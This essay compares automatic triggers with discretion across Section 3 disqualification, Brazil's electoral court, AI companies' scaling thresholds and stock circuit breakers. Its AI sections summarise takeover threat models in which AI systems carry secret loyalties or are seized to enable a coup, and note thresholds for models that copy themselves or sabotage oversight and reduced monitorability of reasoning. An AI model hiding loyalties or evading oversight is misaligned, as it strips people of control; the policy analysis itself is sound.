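Section 3 applies to anyone who swore to support the Constitution as a member of Congress, an officer of the United States, a state legislator, or a state executive or judicial officer, and later engaged in insurrection or rebellion, or gave aid or comfort to the country's enemies. It barred a former state judge who fought for the Confederacy from any civil or military office, federal or state, but a farmer who fought beside him and had never held office could still run for Congress.

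Congress can lift the bar by a two-thirds vote of each house, which today means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. As written, the bar is a fully automatic trigger with an override that is hard to use. The text doesn't specify who establishes the facts or who declares that they amount to insurrection.

### The argument that the bar applies by itself

Law professors Baude and Paulsen argue that the bar in Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment takes legal effect as soon as someone meets its conditions. Section 3 begins "No person shall be", the same words that the Constitution uses to set minimum ages for members of Congress. A 20-year-old is ineligible for the Senate without Congress having to pass a law. The Thirteenth Amendment likewise ended slavery on the day it took effect, although it gave Congress power to enforce the ban.

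The Constitution defines treason but leaves conviction to a court, which needs two witnesses to the same act or a confession in open court. Impeachment requires action by the House and the Senate. The drafters of Section 3 knew of both procedures but did not require either.

Baude and Paulsen accept that somebody still has to apply the bar. A rule is *self-executing* if it has legal force without further legislation, and *self-enforcing* only if it also takes effect in practice without anyone applying it. A speed limit binds drivers as soon as it comes into force, but a speeding driver pays a fine only if somebody records the speed.

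In their view, anyone whose job includes judging eligibility for office must apply Section 3, using existing procedures. Results were uneven after 6 January 2021, when a crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. In Georgia, a judge heard evidence against Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and found no persuasive sign that she had helped the attack after taking her oath on 3 January. Arizona's supreme court rejected challenges to three other politicians because state law gave private citizens no way to bring them.

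### The argument that Congress must act first

In *Sweeping and Forcing the President into Section 3*, Blackman and Tillman (2023) argue that Section 3 cannot support a challenge to a candidate until Congress passes a statute authorising such lawsuits. They say a defendant needs no legislation to use the Constitution as a shield, by objecting that the government is acting unconstitutionally. But a challenge to a candidate uses the Constitution as a sword, to demand that a court act against someone else, and that generally requires a statute authorising the lawsuit. The paper replied to an early version of Baude and Paulsen's article, and Trump's lawyers filed the reply in the Colorado case.

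Blackman and Tillman also dispute the comparison with age limits. William Claiborne of Tennessee entered the House of Representatives in 1797 at 22, although the minimum is 25, and voters re-elected him before he reached that age. The Senate swore in John Henry Eaton at 28, although its minimum is 30. Blackman and Tillman infer that each house may enforce these limits or ignore them. The cases show that the age limits are not self-enforcing, which Baude and Paulsen do not deny, but are poor evidence that the limits have no legal force without a statute. When West Virginia elected a 29-year-old senator in 1934, he waited until his thirtieth birthday to take the oath.

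The main precedent for requiring legislation is *Griffin's Case* (1869). A Virginia court had convicted Caesar Griffin, a Black man, of shooting with intent to kill. The judge, Hugh Sheffey, had been a state legislator before the war and had voted in 1862 for measures to support the Confederacy. Nobody disputed that Section 3 described him. Griffin argued that Sheffey had stopped being a judge when the amendment took effect and that the conviction was therefore void. A federal judge agreed, but Chief Justice Salmon Chase, sitting in a lower court, reversed the decision.

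Chase reasoned that if the many Southern officials in Sheffey's position had all lost their offices at once, every sentence, deed and sheriff's sale they had handled since then would be invalid. He concluded that determining who was ineligible required proceedings and evidence, which Congress had to provide for.

Baude and Paulsen object that inconvenient results cannot change a clear text. They also suggest that Chase may have had a less drastic way to uphold the conviction. Under the de facto officer doctrine, the acts of someone who appears to hold an office lawfully can remain valid even if that person has no right to it. The doctrine separates whether an official has lost the office from whether everything the official did in the meantime is void, which Chase treated as one question. A law with an automatic trigger can settle the second question in advance by stating which decisions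 remain valid.

Chase may also have contradicted himself. According to a later report of the treason case against Jefferson Davis, the Confederacy's president, Chase had accepted a few months before *Griffin's Case* that Section 3 already punished Davis and so prevented his prosecution. The legal historian Gerard Magliocca asks how Section 3 could apply automatically for Davis but not for Black defendants. Blackman and Tillman answer that Davis used it as a defense against prosecution, while Griffin used it to challenge his conviction. They also distrust the report because its publisher was a former Confederate general and the opposing lawyer in *Griffin's Case*.

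### How officials applied it

Less than a year after ratification, Senator Lyman Trumbull told Congress that hundreds of men were holding office in violation of Section 3. Some states removed their own officials, including a sheriff in North Carolina and a judge in Louisiana. In 1870 Congress passed a law that let federal attorneys sue to remove disqualified people from non-legislative offices and made it a crime to hold or seek office while disqualified. The House and the Senate decided whether their own members were disqualified.

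Congress soon began lifting the bar for individuals, sometimes after they had won an election, and in 1872 it passed an amnesty for all but several hundred senior figures. Stephens returned to the House the following year. Congress lifted the bar for the rest in 1898. It dropped the 1870 law's criminal penalty in 1909 and its provision for lawsuits in 1948, both while reorganising federal law, probably because it thought them obsolete.

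One later use of the disqualification clause shows the risk of leaving the finding to politicians. In 1919 the House excluded Victor Berger, a socialist convicted under the Espionage Act for opposing American involvement in the First World War. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1921, and the House seated Berger after he won again in 1922.

In September 2022 a New Mexico court removed Couy Griffin, a county commissioner who had joined the crowd at the Capitol on January 6, 2021. State law let any citizen ask a court to remove someone who held an office unlawfully. The judge found that Griffin had helped to mobilise the crowd, and that this was enough to disqualify him even though he had not been violent himself. According to the ruling, Griffin lost his right to the office on the day of the attack, but he kept the job for another 20 months because no court had yet ruled on it.

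### Colorado's attempt to exclude Trump

In September 2023 four Republican and two unaffiliated voters asked a Colorado court to keep Trump off the state's Republican primary ballot. After a five-day trial, the judge found that he had engaged in insurrection but ruled that Section 3 does not cover the presidency, which it does not mention by name. In December the state supreme court reversed that ruling by four votes to three and ordered officials to leave him off the ballot, but suspended the order so he could appeal. The US Supreme Court decided the case on 4 March 2024, the day before the primary.

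| Question | Colorado trial court | Colorado Supreme Court | US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Trump engage in insurrection? | Yes | Yes | Did not decide |
| Does Section 3 cover the presidency? | No | Yes | Did not decide |
| Could Colorado keep him off the ballot? | No | Yes | No |

In *Trump v. Anderson* (2024), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that a state may not use Section 3 to exclude a presidential candidate. States have different standards of proof and rules of evidence, and some have no procedure for excluding an ineligible candidate, so a candidate could be eligible in one state and ineligible in another on the same facts. Maine's secretary of state had already excluded Trump by administrative order. The Court's opinion extended this rule to all federal offices but left states free to apply Section 3 to their own officials, as New Mexico had done.

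Five justices went further, relying partly on *Griffin's Case*. They reasoned that Section 3 penalises particular people, so somebody has to determine who they are, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to prescribe how. Justice Barrett agreed with the result but would have decided only that states cannot enforce the bar against presidential candidates.

Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson objected that the five-justice majority had decided questions that were not before the Court. Lifting Section 3's bar takes a two-thirds vote of each house, yet if the bar has no effect without a statute, a simple majority can disable it by repealing the statute or declining to pass one. The three justices also feared that the ruling would stop a defendant from objecting to prosecution by an insurrectionist. Even Blackman and Tillman's theory allows a defendant to use Section 3 as a shield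 in this way without legislation.

Trump's lawyers disputed whether there was an insurrection, whether he had engaged in it, whether Section 3 covers presidents and whether a state could decide any of this. He needed to win only one of these arguments, and he won the last. No higher court has rejected the trial judge's finding about his conduct, but the finding has no legal effect on him. A company whose share of AI chips had plainly passed the threshold for an automatic limit could likewise argue that the agency that announced this had no authority to do so.

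### Whether one state should decide for the rest

Baude and Paulsen (2025), in *Sweeping Section Three Under the Rug*, argue that the ruling rejected only one method of enforcement and that Trump was still ineligible the day after. They read the decision as leaving open whether disqualification needs legislation, while the three justices thought the majority had required it. They also think the ruling was wrong, because the Constitution lets each state legislature decide how to choose its presidential electors.

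The history supports the view that the bar has legal force without legislation. Mark Graber, who has studied the debates of 1866, finds that members of Congress assumed every part of the Fourteenth Amendment was self-executing. The Republican majority feared that former Confederates and their Northern allies would one day control Congress and undo any ordinary law. It put the bar in the Constitution to prevent that, for much the same reason that Kydland and Prescott would ban building on a flood plain. If the bar depends on legislation, a later majority can again choose whether it applies.

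Siegel (2025), in *Narrow but Deep*, accepts Graber's reading but still defends the result. He starts from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank. Maryland would have kept the revenue while people in every state bore the cost, including those who could not vote in Maryland. A state that excludes a presidential candidate also affects people who cannot vote there. If a candidate would otherwise win by 280 electoral votes to 258, but a state with 16 of those 280 votes removes the candidate from its ballot and the opponent wins that state, the candidate loses by 264 to 274. One state's judges would then have reversed the result of a national election.

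Siegel answers the objection that an ineligible candidate should not win anywhere by separating the question of whether someone is ineligible from the question of who has authority to decide it. Ilya Somin, another legal scholar, argues that state enforcement could protect the whole country, because individual voters have little reason to study a candidate's record. Siegel finds no evidence that the drafters of Section 3 had that problem in mind.

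Siegel gives a good reason not to let one state make the final decision, but Colorado's decision was not final. The US Supreme Court could have reviewed the finding of insurrection and given one answer for every state. The Court would then have had to decide the eligibility of a leading candidate in the middle of an election, using a record from a five-day trial, and many Americans would have rejected the answer either way. The justices may have preferred a ruling about authority because it let them avoid that decision. Officials who have to announce that a powerful person or company has crossed a threshold will also be tempted to avoid deciding.

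### What Congress has done since

Trump won the election in November 2024. Congress could still have considered Section 3 when it counted the electoral votes on 6 January 2025, but no member objected. Under a 2022 law, a fifth of the members of each house must sign an objection, and it must concern either the certification of the electors or the way they voted. Lawyers disagreed about whether a candidate's ineligibility was a valid ground for objecting.

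A House bill introduced in 2021 would have let the attorney general sue to bar insurrectionists from office, but it did not pass. After the Supreme Court's ruling, Representative Jamie Raskin said he would revive such legislation. Congress does not appear to have enacted any.

An older federal law makes insurrection a crime and bars anyone convicted of it from federal office. The special counsel who prosecuted Trump over the 2020 election did not charge him with that crime, and dropped the case after Trump won the 2024 election. Even if Congress passed a new law, the president could fire the attorney general who enforced it, so the law would be least useful against a sitting president.

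### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil has a specialized court, the Superior Electoral Court, that runs national elections and rules on who may stand in them. Under the Clean Record law of 2010, politicians become ineligible when a panel of judges convicts them of any of a long list of crimes, even if they can still appeal. The law also set an eight-year ban for candidates who abuse political power in an election. The ban follows automatically from a judicial decision.

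In June 2023, in a case brought by a rival party, Brazil's electoral court ruled five to two that former president Jair Bolsonaro had abused his power. Three months before the 2022 election, he had summoned foreign ambassadors to his residence and told them, without evidence, that Brazil's voting machines were unreliable, while state television broadcast the meeting. The ruling made him ineligible for office until 2030 and applied nationwide at once. The judges only had to decide whether he had abused his power, which is easier to establish than insurrection.

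Bolsonaro's supporters called the ruling political persecution, and allies in Congress proposed cutting the ban from eight years to two. He appealed, but he could not plausibly argue, as Trump had, that a different body had the authority to decide the case.

A clear procedure can still produce a wrong result. In 2018 Brazil's electoral court barred Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was leading the polls for president, because an appeals court had upheld his corruption conviction. Jair Bolsonaro won that election. In 2021 Brazil's Supreme Court annulled the conviction because the trial court had lacked jurisdiction. The 2018 election could not be rerun, though Lula won the presidency in 2022.

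A specialised court also doesn't remove doubts about who chooses the judges. The president appoints two of the court's seven members from lists of lawyers drawn up by the Supreme Court. Lula filled both seats in May 2023, and both appointees voted to bar Bolsonaro a month later. Bolsonaro had appointed one of the two dissenters to the Supreme Court.

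## Safety thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Each AI company writes its own safety thresholds, tests its own models against them and decides what to do when a model crosses one.

Most of these policies consist of *if-then commitments*. A company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, chooses a way to test for it, and promises safeguards or a pause if a model has it. For example, a company might promise that if a model can significantly help a science graduate make a biological weapon, the company will block such requests and protect the model from theft. Legislators in California, New York and the EU have drawn on these policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

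### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlights the company's commitment to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for a level. The policy left the higher levels for later, which Anthropic compared to "building the airplane while flying it".

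From October 2024, the policy required Anthropic to show that each new model was far enough below the thresholds. This put the burden of proof on the company, as the EU's AI Act does for models above its computing-power threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction, so as a precaution it released the model on 22 May 2025 with the stricter third-level safeguards, including filters for dangerous requests and stronger security.

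Eight days earlier, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had relaxed that level's security standard, so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from the few employees capable of theft. That reasoning is plausible, but the company relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

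The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the revisions went in both directions.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more tests, not automatically to stricter safeguards | New threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for models that help states develop weapons |
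| 2.2, May 2025 | Third-level security excludes sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause | Public safety goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.2, April 2026 | – | A trust that oversees the company can demand outside review |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer employees must see the complete risk reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report |

### Why the company dropped the pause

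On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company itself publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months.

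Anthropic's main reason is that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Suppose a careful developer's models cause 2 units of expected harm a year, and a competitor's models would cause 5 units for the same amount of use. If the careful developer pauses and all its customers switch to the competitor, expected harm rises by 3 units. If only a quarter of them switch, it falls to 1.25 units. The argument therefore depends on how many customers would switch and how much more dangerous the competitor is. Every developer can also make this argument about its competitors, and each has a reason to think itself the careful one.

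Anthropic's other reason is that fixed lists of safeguards proved "overly rigid". It now expects developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe, without specifying in advance what the argument must contain. This avoids requiring outdated safeguards, but it makes it harder for anyone to show that the company has fallen short. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

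Anthropic still promises to delay models that cross the threshold for automated research in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that the models are safe, it will also delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. A single competitor that is close behind and cannot show that its model is safe would release Anthropic from both promises. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has written that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", so the first promise will seldom apply.

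### Breach, new information or escape clause

Critics argue that Anthropic made an unconditional promise while it was easy to keep and withdrew it when it began to restrict the company. The timing gives them some support, since Anthropic changed the policy two weeks after admitting that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached a threshold. But no public evidence shows that Anthropic lacked any safeguard the old policy required at the time. Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses and others do not, "has not yet arisen".

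Anthropic did not commit a breach in the ordinary sense when it dropped the promise, because its board had the power to change the policy and the company published the new version. New information explains part of the change. The tests had become less conclusive, and competitors had not made the same binding promise. But Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, and anyone could have foreseen that some of them might not pause.

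Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. From October 2024, the policy also let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. To use this escape clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. By its own account, the situation the clause described had not arisen, so it could not easily have relied on the clause. It rewrote the policy instead, which was an override in the terms used for governments.

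The episode fits the theory of time inconsistency fairly well, because Anthropic, like Barro and Gordon's government, benefited from being believed before keeping its promise became difficult. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for responsible practices, though he does not list the pause among those practices. Even a company that fully meant its promise in 2023 would have had a reason to drop it once a pause might make it fall behind the leading developers.

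### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic crosses the automated-research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration is likely.

In the policy's example of doubling, larger training runs and better methods together are normally worth a ninefold increase in computing power each year, so two years of progress are worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). A developer that makes this much progress in one year has doubled its pace.

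*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with an AI system, traces how Anthropic applied this definition. In August the company estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example, that factor would produce a 76-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one.

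METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. When the estimate is this close to the threshold, the result depends on judgments about the normal pace of progress and how much of the acceleration came from automation. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, reports that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That alone would not meet the threshold, which uses a different baseline and depends on what caused the increase.

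Outsiders could not settle the question, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That danger is real, but the redactions leave the public to rely on METR's conclusions without being able to check them.

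Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its investor filings changed within weeks. On 26 October it had not designated any model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it warned that it might meet the threshold imminently and might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing. On 9 November it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on expected progress.

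A company that acts on expected progress avoids the delay that made bank capital a poor warning at Silicon Valley Bank, because measured progress lags behind the research that produced it. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. According to Zinner, the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected. He also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. The clearest statement may have appeared in the prospectus because investors can sue if a prospectus is misleading.

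### What Anthropic did next

Meeting the threshold did not require a pause. The policy calls for Anthropic to record all critical work on AI development and use AI to look for threats from employees and from the models. It also calls for research on protecting models from the best-resourced attackers, and outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. The company had already reached one related goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 its automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters had met a target, set in February, of matching or exceeding the outside researchers the company pays to find such weaknesses.

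On 30 November Amodei announced further steps. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and the quality of its alignment work, which aims to make models behave as intended. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve later models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

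These steps resemble what the 2023 policy promised, because the company slowed down while it improved its safeguards. But Anthropic presented them as voluntary and chose their length itself. Amodei still called a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but said the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might reach a dangerous level in only six more generations. Six waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using older models during each wait. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

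Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the October filing, that the company would not slow down on its own. The six-week delay shows that it will, to a limited extent. Anthropic used its discretion to do more than its policy demanded, as European authorities did when they required bank buffers even though the formula gave zero, but it could use the same discretion to end the delay.

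### OpenAI's ratings and the case of Mythos Preview

OpenAI rates its models for each type of danger under its Preparedness Framework. It must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, according to a Korean forum's summary, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026).

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity and released it with added protections against misuse for hacking. The threshold worked as an if-then commitment should, because it tied a finding about a capability to safeguards the company had promised beforehand.

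Anthropic handled a similar danger without a threshold. In April 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, models that might sabotage human oversight, and automated research, but not cyberattacks, so general release would not have crossed a cyber threshold in the company's policy.

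Discretion led to the stronger restriction in this case. But customers and competitors could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and a company under more commercial pressure might have decided differently.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to meet the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In tests led by experts, it had found such flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

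OpenAI paused Astra about a month before its release because the model had triggered safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). It released the model two days after announcing the rating. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI released it to some organisations for defensive uses only, and planned to open more advanced functions in stages to people who protect computer systems.

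The Critical rating therefore led to a short pause and a restricted release, but did not keep the model off the market. This is consistent with the framework, which requires sufficient safeguards and lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient. There was some reason to doubt that the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI's own tests, according to InfoQ, found a substantial decline in how well people could monitor the model by reading its written reasoning, one way to catch misbehaviour.

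OpenAI's framework also contains a version of the argument that Anthropic adopted in 2026. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Because OpenAI wrote this condition in advance, using it would be less surprising than Anthropic's rewriting of its policy. But the clause makes OpenAI's safeguards depend on how its least careful competitor behaves, and OpenAI decides when the clause applies.

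### When one company is author, judge and subject

In each government system, at least two bodies share these roles. For example, examiners check the capital a bank reports. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's staff assess the risk, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the oversight trust must also approve a risk report if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

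In October 2024, in its first review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. A bank that missed a deadline could not extend it itself, though in this case the lapse was trivial, the explanation was reasonable and Anthropic disclosed the lapse voluntarily.

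Anthropic has added some outside checks. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. These measures make it harder to hide that a threshold has been crossed, but none lets an outsider impose the response.

California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek fines if they do not. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes its reasons, so the duty is a form of comply-or-explain. Anthropic uses a separate document to meet that law, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

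The policy recommends a more thorough solution: third parties would decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. If governments applied this rule to all leading developers, it would also answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because a careful company would no longer lose ground to a careless one. Developers outside those governments' reach would remain a problem.

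None of these thresholds measures concentration of power, and no leading AI company appears to have one that does. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's comes closest, because its automated-research threshold is partly a response to the danger of "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", though it measures the speed of research rather than who benefits from it. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that even a company's chief executive could not easily get around, but it does not promise to adopt them alone.

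## Whether fast-moving threats need automatic responses

Most of the procedures described so far are slow. European banks have up to a year to meet a higher capital buffer, and the EU's deficit rules allow 16 months before sanctions. If AI could help a small group seize power within days, officials who waited to judge the evidence might decide too late. This risk is the best argument for setting the response in advance.

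### How AI could speed up a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a head of state or a company's chief executive could seize power without the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers if AI systems could do their work. Anyone who seizes power today needs these people, and any of them can refuse.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey that leader alone. Someone who helps build the systems could give them secret loyalties, which might spread if those systems helped build their successors. Or a few people inside a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into computer networks.

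Stead and Hobbs distinguish these dangers by speed. A company or country may build up a lead gradually, but the lead may widen rapidly if AI begins to automate AI research in one place. Control may also change hands almost instantly if someone hacks the systems or takes them over by force.

When power concentrates gradually, legislatures have time to deliberate. The five largest owners of AI computing power have been gaining about four percentage points of share a year, according to Epoch AI's figures. A legislature could debate a limit for a year and still pass a law that could work, though their share would be somewhat higher by then. But if someone took control of AI systems that already ran a country's police and army, the change might take minutes, and the new controller could use those systems to stop the legislature from meeting. No legislature could write a law in that time. The EU's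 AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

The response to a sudden seizure of power must be prepared in advance, but people can still decide when to use it. Speed justifies automating that decision only if people could not make it in time. An automatic trigger also needs something to measure, and an AI system's secret loyalty might not affect any indicator until someone used it.

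### Whether institutions would slow AI down

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will arrive at the slower pace at which people and organisations change (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay by two of them, argues that adoption lags decades behind invention where safety matters. If they are right, replacing an army with AI would take years of contracts, budgets and trials, which legislators could see and stop.

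Kapoor and his co-authors also question how soon AI will automate AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it performs on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. But on 10 November, the day they published, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research, a judgment it based partly on what it expected from future models.

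The argument from slow adoption is more convincing for hospitals and law firms than for people trying to seize power. Much of what slows adoption is caution, such as safety rules and professional standards, which a ruler who wanted obedient drones could ignore. Slow adoption also gives little protection once it is complete, because an army that took ten years to automate might still be taken over in one night. But a government could use those ten years to make sure that no one person controlled all the systems, for example by buying them from several developers and requiring separate commanders to approve their use.

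### Stock-market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges use automatic triggers because prices can fall faster than officials can meet. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set percentage. US exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost more than a fifth of its value in one day in 1987.

Under the current rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, falls 7% below its previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The company that publishes the index calculates it every second, and a computer system signals a halt as soon as the index reaches a threshold.

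Before 2020, US circuit breakers had halted the market on only one day, in October 1997. In 2020, they halted it four times in ten days as COVID-19 spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group set up by the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, gives the times of these halts to the second.

| Date | 7% halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
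|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | 9:34:13 | down 7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | 9:35:44 | down 9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | 9:30:01 | down 12% |
| 18 March 2020 | 12:56:17 | down 5.2% |

On 16 March the halt began one second after the market opened, before most of the 500 shares had started trading normally. No committee could have acted so quickly. But CME, the exchange where investors trade futures on the index, stopped its own market manually. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading about a minute later. Investors traded about 4,400 contracts in those minutes.

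The market still closed more than 7% down on three of the four days with halts. The MWCB Working Group judged the halts by whether trading became calmer, and found that prices fluctuated less after each one. It concluded that the halts appeared to have worked and had done no harm. But the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and prices might have settled without the halts. Hui Chen, an economist at MIT Sloan who studies circuit breakers, told the business school that the data showed no obvious sign of a malfunctioning market before the halts, and that they may have been unnecessary.

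Even if Chen is right, the mistake did little harm. Investors could not trade for 15 minutes, and all 500 shares were trading again within another 15. The law did not force anyone to sell, and nobody had to prove wrongdoing.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016, after a market crash the previous summer. It halted trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day when the move reached 7%. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell 5%. Trading resumed after the halt, and seven minutes later the fall reached 7%.

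On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, and the first halt took up 15 minutes of that, leaving investors less than 15 minutes to trade. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that the regulator also said the rule had amplified price swings.

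China's thresholds, 5% and 7%, were low for such a volatile market, and they were close together. An index that starts at 100 and falls 5% has to lose only another 2.1% to reach the second threshold, 93. Under the US rule, the first halt comes at 93, and the index must lose another 6.5% to reach the second threshold, 87. Investors in China who still wanted to sell after the first halt therefore had good reason to do so quickly, before trading stopped again.

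Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Economists who have studied the trades disagree about how much the circuit breaker contributed. But American experience also suggests that low thresholds cause trouble. In 1997 the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, or about 4.5%, which triggered a 30-minute halt. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the index had fallen to the next threshold and the market closed for the day. The exchanges then replaced the point thresholds with wider percentage thresholds. After March 2020 the working group considered lowering the first threshold from 7% to 5%, but rejected the idea because of the 1997 experience.

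### Why a nearby threshold can make a fall worse

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain how expecting a halt can bring it closer. In their model, optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares, which is safe only while they can sell quickly if bad news arrives. They cannot sell during a halt, so they have to sell shares to repay their loans before it begins. The price must then fall until pessimistic investors are willing to hold the shares.

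Suppose that optimists value a share at 100 and pessimists at 90, and that optimists own 80% of the wealth. Without a halt, the price is roughly the average of the two values, weighted by wealth:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98

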